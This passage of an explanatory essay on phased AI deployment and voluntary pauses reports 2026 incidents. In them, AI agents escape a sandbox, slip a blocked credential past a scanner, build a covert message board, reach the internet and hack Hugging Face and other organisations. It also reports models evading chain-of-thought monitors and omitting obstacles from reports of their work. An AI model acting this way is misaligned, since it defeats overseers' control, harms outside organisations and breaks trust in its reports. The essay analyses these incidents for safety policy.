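| Authority | A finance director who can stop payments alone, and a deputy for nights | The willingness to use it, because customers would notice at once |
| Credentials | A payment key that only the executor uses | The freedom to cancel the key, if other software now depends on it |
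| Earlier version | The old model, rules and prompts, plus clerks who can do the work | Most of the clerks, and the old model if its provider has retired it |
| Undoing actions | A ledger that identifies every affected refund, and a way to recover the money | Enough staff to contact everyone affected |

As in phase 3, a single refund with no matching order should stop payments. For improper refunds that the gate can't prevent, such as payments to customers who turn out to have lied, the shop needs a number. Suppose one case in 1,000 normally turns out this way, or 1.9 a day. If these cases are independent, the chance of seeing seven or more in one day is

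1 − Σ e^(−1.9) × 1.9ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 0 to 6, ≈ 0.35%.

A trigger of seven would cause a false alarm about once every 290 days. If the rate rose fivefold, the trigger would stop payments on the first day 84% of the time. The shop should choose the trigger before launch, because on the day, angry customers will be more visible to managers than the losses.

The finance director should cancel the payment key at the payment provider, because a stop command sent to the executor works only if the executor is functioning properly. The shop also has to cancel unused approvals and look for accounts an attacker may have created.

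Keeping the earlier version available is the hardest requirement, because that version includes people. If a clerk needs five minutes to handle a case from scratch, 1,900 cases would take about 158 hours, or a full day's work for 20 clerks. The 100 cases a day that the shop reserves for its clerks are enough for only one or two of them to keep up their skills. Narrowing the phase is much easier. If the shop returned to the $50 cap, the clerks would get only the 380 or so larger refunds a day, and two of them could review those while the agent went on answering everyone else.

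Staff can't take back an email, but the executor could hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff could cancel bad ones before the money is paid, rather than try to recover it afterwards. Honest customers would wait an extra day. The shop should also practise switching the agent off for an hour on an ordinary weekday, which could reveal, with little disruption, that another program was using the payment key.

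### Internal use of a long-running model

AI companies had to hold, narrow or reverse phases several times in 2026. In a July 20 post, OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods, which it had opened to employees for limited, monitored use. In one experiment, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it instead followed the project's own instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

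In another case, a scanner blocked a credential, and the model then disguised it to get it through, using steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but it timed out, so the low rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the action.

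The sandbox was the boundary that failed. OpenAI noticed the failure through its own monitoring but gave no dates to show how quickly. The reversal worked because the company had opened the phase to few people. OpenAI later restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had much more warning of its most serious incident and reacted more slowly. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives the dates.

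- **May 12:** During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software to isolated machines. The notes grew into a message board.
- **May 26:** By this date, agents had used the same service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the service improperly. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
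- **July 5:** After the service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **July 7:** Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them with their test questions.
- **July 19 and 20:** An alert about OpenAI's own network started an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI began to contain it.

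The failed boundary was the test machines' isolation from the internet. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the system was in testing, before any phase of deployment. OpenAI contained the activity 55 days after its staff first saw signs of it and nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion on July 16. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked.

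OpenAI received an alert on June 27 but had no rule requiring it to stop in response. It revoked credentials on July 5, then restarted two days later without understanding what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July 5 response didn't know the message board was significant, although another team had seen it in May. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

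Rebuilding the service also didn't restore an earlier version of the model. The agents that recreated the message board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model, so the model may have learned to misuse the machines that staff had cleaned. OpenAI later quarantined the model's weights.

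OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using hindsight from this incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they would detect a new one. The outside review doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the review doesn't cover the decision of June 27.

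### The August pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

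OpenAI's two-week training pause was a narrowing, since smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, because the company was also preparing for Astra, which had not been involved in the breach.

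KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that on July 30, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the test environments were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic found the breaches itself, but some had gone unrecognised for about three months.

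In mid-August, Anthropic still maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed a partial pause of its own, which *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasted with that earlier position. Like OpenAI, it had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

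### What monitoring costs

In OpenAI's expanded monitoring, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on June 27 the run continued.

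The overhead mentioned earlier is roughly 20%, though it varies widely between workloads. At that rate, OpenAI could do about 83% as much monitored work on a fixed budget (1 / 1.2). The overhead applies only to monitored work, not to all of the company's computing. For comparison, experts cited by Forlini estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face breach cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding delayed research and damage to other companies.

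A monitor can catch dangerous actions only in the activity it covers. In a pilot exercise earlier in the year, METR estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. By Manheim and Homewood's measure of supervision, a monitor that recognised 90% of the dangerous actions in that traffic would detect about 68% to 85% of all dangerous actions. METR also found ways agents could have escaped monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

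### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, four weeks after it first said that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. The model was available to the public, but advanced cybersecurity work was initially open only to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow.

To decide whether the model was ready, OpenAI built a test using lessons from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra attempted none. This is the right kind of evidence because the test is based on a real failure, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so outsiders can't work out how high Astra's true rate could be.

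OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it includes less incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's public use with tools, which it says takes significant compute. It was therefore using more compute on a safeguard that had become less reliable against a model trying to defeat it. OpenAI responds that alignment is the main protection and monitoring an extra layer, which makes its safety argument depend more on the alignment tests.

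The monitor can also interrupt users' legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. A business that depends on the API therefore needs its own fallback, much as the shop does.

### A second pause and a withheld model

On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI noticed the problem, paused its most capable models, and resumed training and internal use on October 1. The breach was again between training machines and the internet, but OpenAI responded much faster. OpenAI counted 11 days between the pause and the restart, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so the pause must have begun on the day the company noticed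 the problem.

OpenAI also took more precautions before restarting than it had in July. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to communicate between machines that should have been isolated. After fixing these, the company resumed training without live internet access. Models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

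OpenAI concluded that its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort may still exist, and the long-running model had already spent an hour looking for one.

In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its newest public model. The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI found the problem before release, and no outside boundary failed. Holding a phase is far less disruptive than reversing one, and here customers lost nothing they already had because GPT-6 Astra remained available.

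### Since October

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after withholding its predecessor. In between, the company built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI also tightened the default cyber restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

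According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. thezvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

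The omissions are awkward because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it communicated poorly about completed work. GPT-6.2 may still do this much better than GPT-6.1. But OpenAI had not announced a score that a model must reach, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the company judged it differently.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. It had already postponed one model's full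 internal deployment and used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

### Where phasing has to start

These incidents and two more cases from KTVU's list, at Meta and Google, suggest that phased deployment has to begin with training and internal use instead of public release.

| Incident | Stage | What failed | Who noticed, and how soon |
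|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | Sandbox | OpenAI, through monitored use; no dates given |
| Hugging Face | Training and testing | Isolation from the internet | OpenAI staff saw signs in late May; the company contained it on July 20 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Cybersecurity testing | Misconfigured test environments | Anthropic, up to about three months later |
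| Meta's Muse | Cybersecurity testing by an outside firm | A misconfiguration that allowed internet access | Meta disclosed it on August 5 |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | Cybersecurity testing in May | Limits on reaching outside systems | Google disclosed it in September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI's September incident | Training | Network configuration | OpenAI, which paused the same day |
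| GPT-6.1 Astra | Final tests before release | The model's own respect for its limits | OpenAI, before release |

None of these failures happened in a product the public was using. A policy that applied only at release would have missed all but the last.

The list is not a fair sample, however, because companies search their test records for this kind of behaviour, and models are told to break into systems in cybersecurity tests. Misconduct in customers' systems may be harder to find or less likely to reach the news. The table therefore shows that serious harm can happen before release, but it doesn't show that models are safer after release.

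The combination of a capable model, useful tools, a faulty boundary and safeguards that testers had switched off explains the Hugging Face breach better than the stage itself does. OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the evaluation behind the breach. A company could recreate the same conditions with a model it released months ago, so switching off safeguards for a test should count as a new phase, with its own entry condition and stronger isolation to compensate.

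The same applies to the refund agent. Before staff turn off the gate to see what the planner would do without it, they should replace the payment key with one that can't move real money.

Outsiders can also examine how companies use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. Amodei now wants legal requirements for risk assessment to cover models that companies use only internally.

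### The dispute over voluntary pauses

Most of these pauses were voluntary, and people disagree about whether companies should promise them in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

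The case for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a related argument that Amodei made in November. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants the industry to slow down.

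One objection is that a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to skip safeguards is strongest. Other critics think even a firm promise would be too weak. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, responded to OpenAI's August slowdown by saying that keeping people in charge will take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. He wants governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems immediately.

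The later pauses give Anthropic's position some support. The company paused part of its training six months after dropping the pledge, and then delayed a model even though no incident had forced it to. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for behaviour that no capability threshold covered. Companies can evidently pause without having promised to, and judgment lets them respond to problems that a written rule would not cover.

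But the same record shows that that judgment can be unreliable. OpenAI's staff let the June evaluation continue, and Anthropic needed a pause soon after suggesting that its guardrails made one unnecessary. A company that pauses also chooses for how long. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model works on its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want faster releases.

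OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is the best example of a promise that worked. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards at the critical level, and the company announced its response the day after concluding that it couldn't rule that level out. Staff didn't have to argue about whether the danger justified a delay. But this is only one case, and OpenAI can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic rewrote its own policy.

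The central disagreement is whether a company would stop for many months while its rivals continued, and no pause so far has tested this. One OpenAI pause lasted two weeks and another lasted 11 days, while Anthropic's delay is planned to last at least six weeks. The two companies also paused training within weeks of each other, so neither was stopped for long while the other kept training.

Binding rules would reduce the disadvantage of being the first developer to hold back. Amodei has called for blocking the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries, since a national law wouldn't bind a foreign competitor. Amodei wants governments to slow development, while Aguirre wants them to stop part of it.

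Until such rules exist, the company that pauses also decides when to restart. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its progress on safety and security isn't satisfactory by January. That promise would be easier to check if Anthropic published in advance what counts as satisfactory and let METR, which agreed in October to evaluate the company's models and safety practices, report on whether Anthropic has met that standard.
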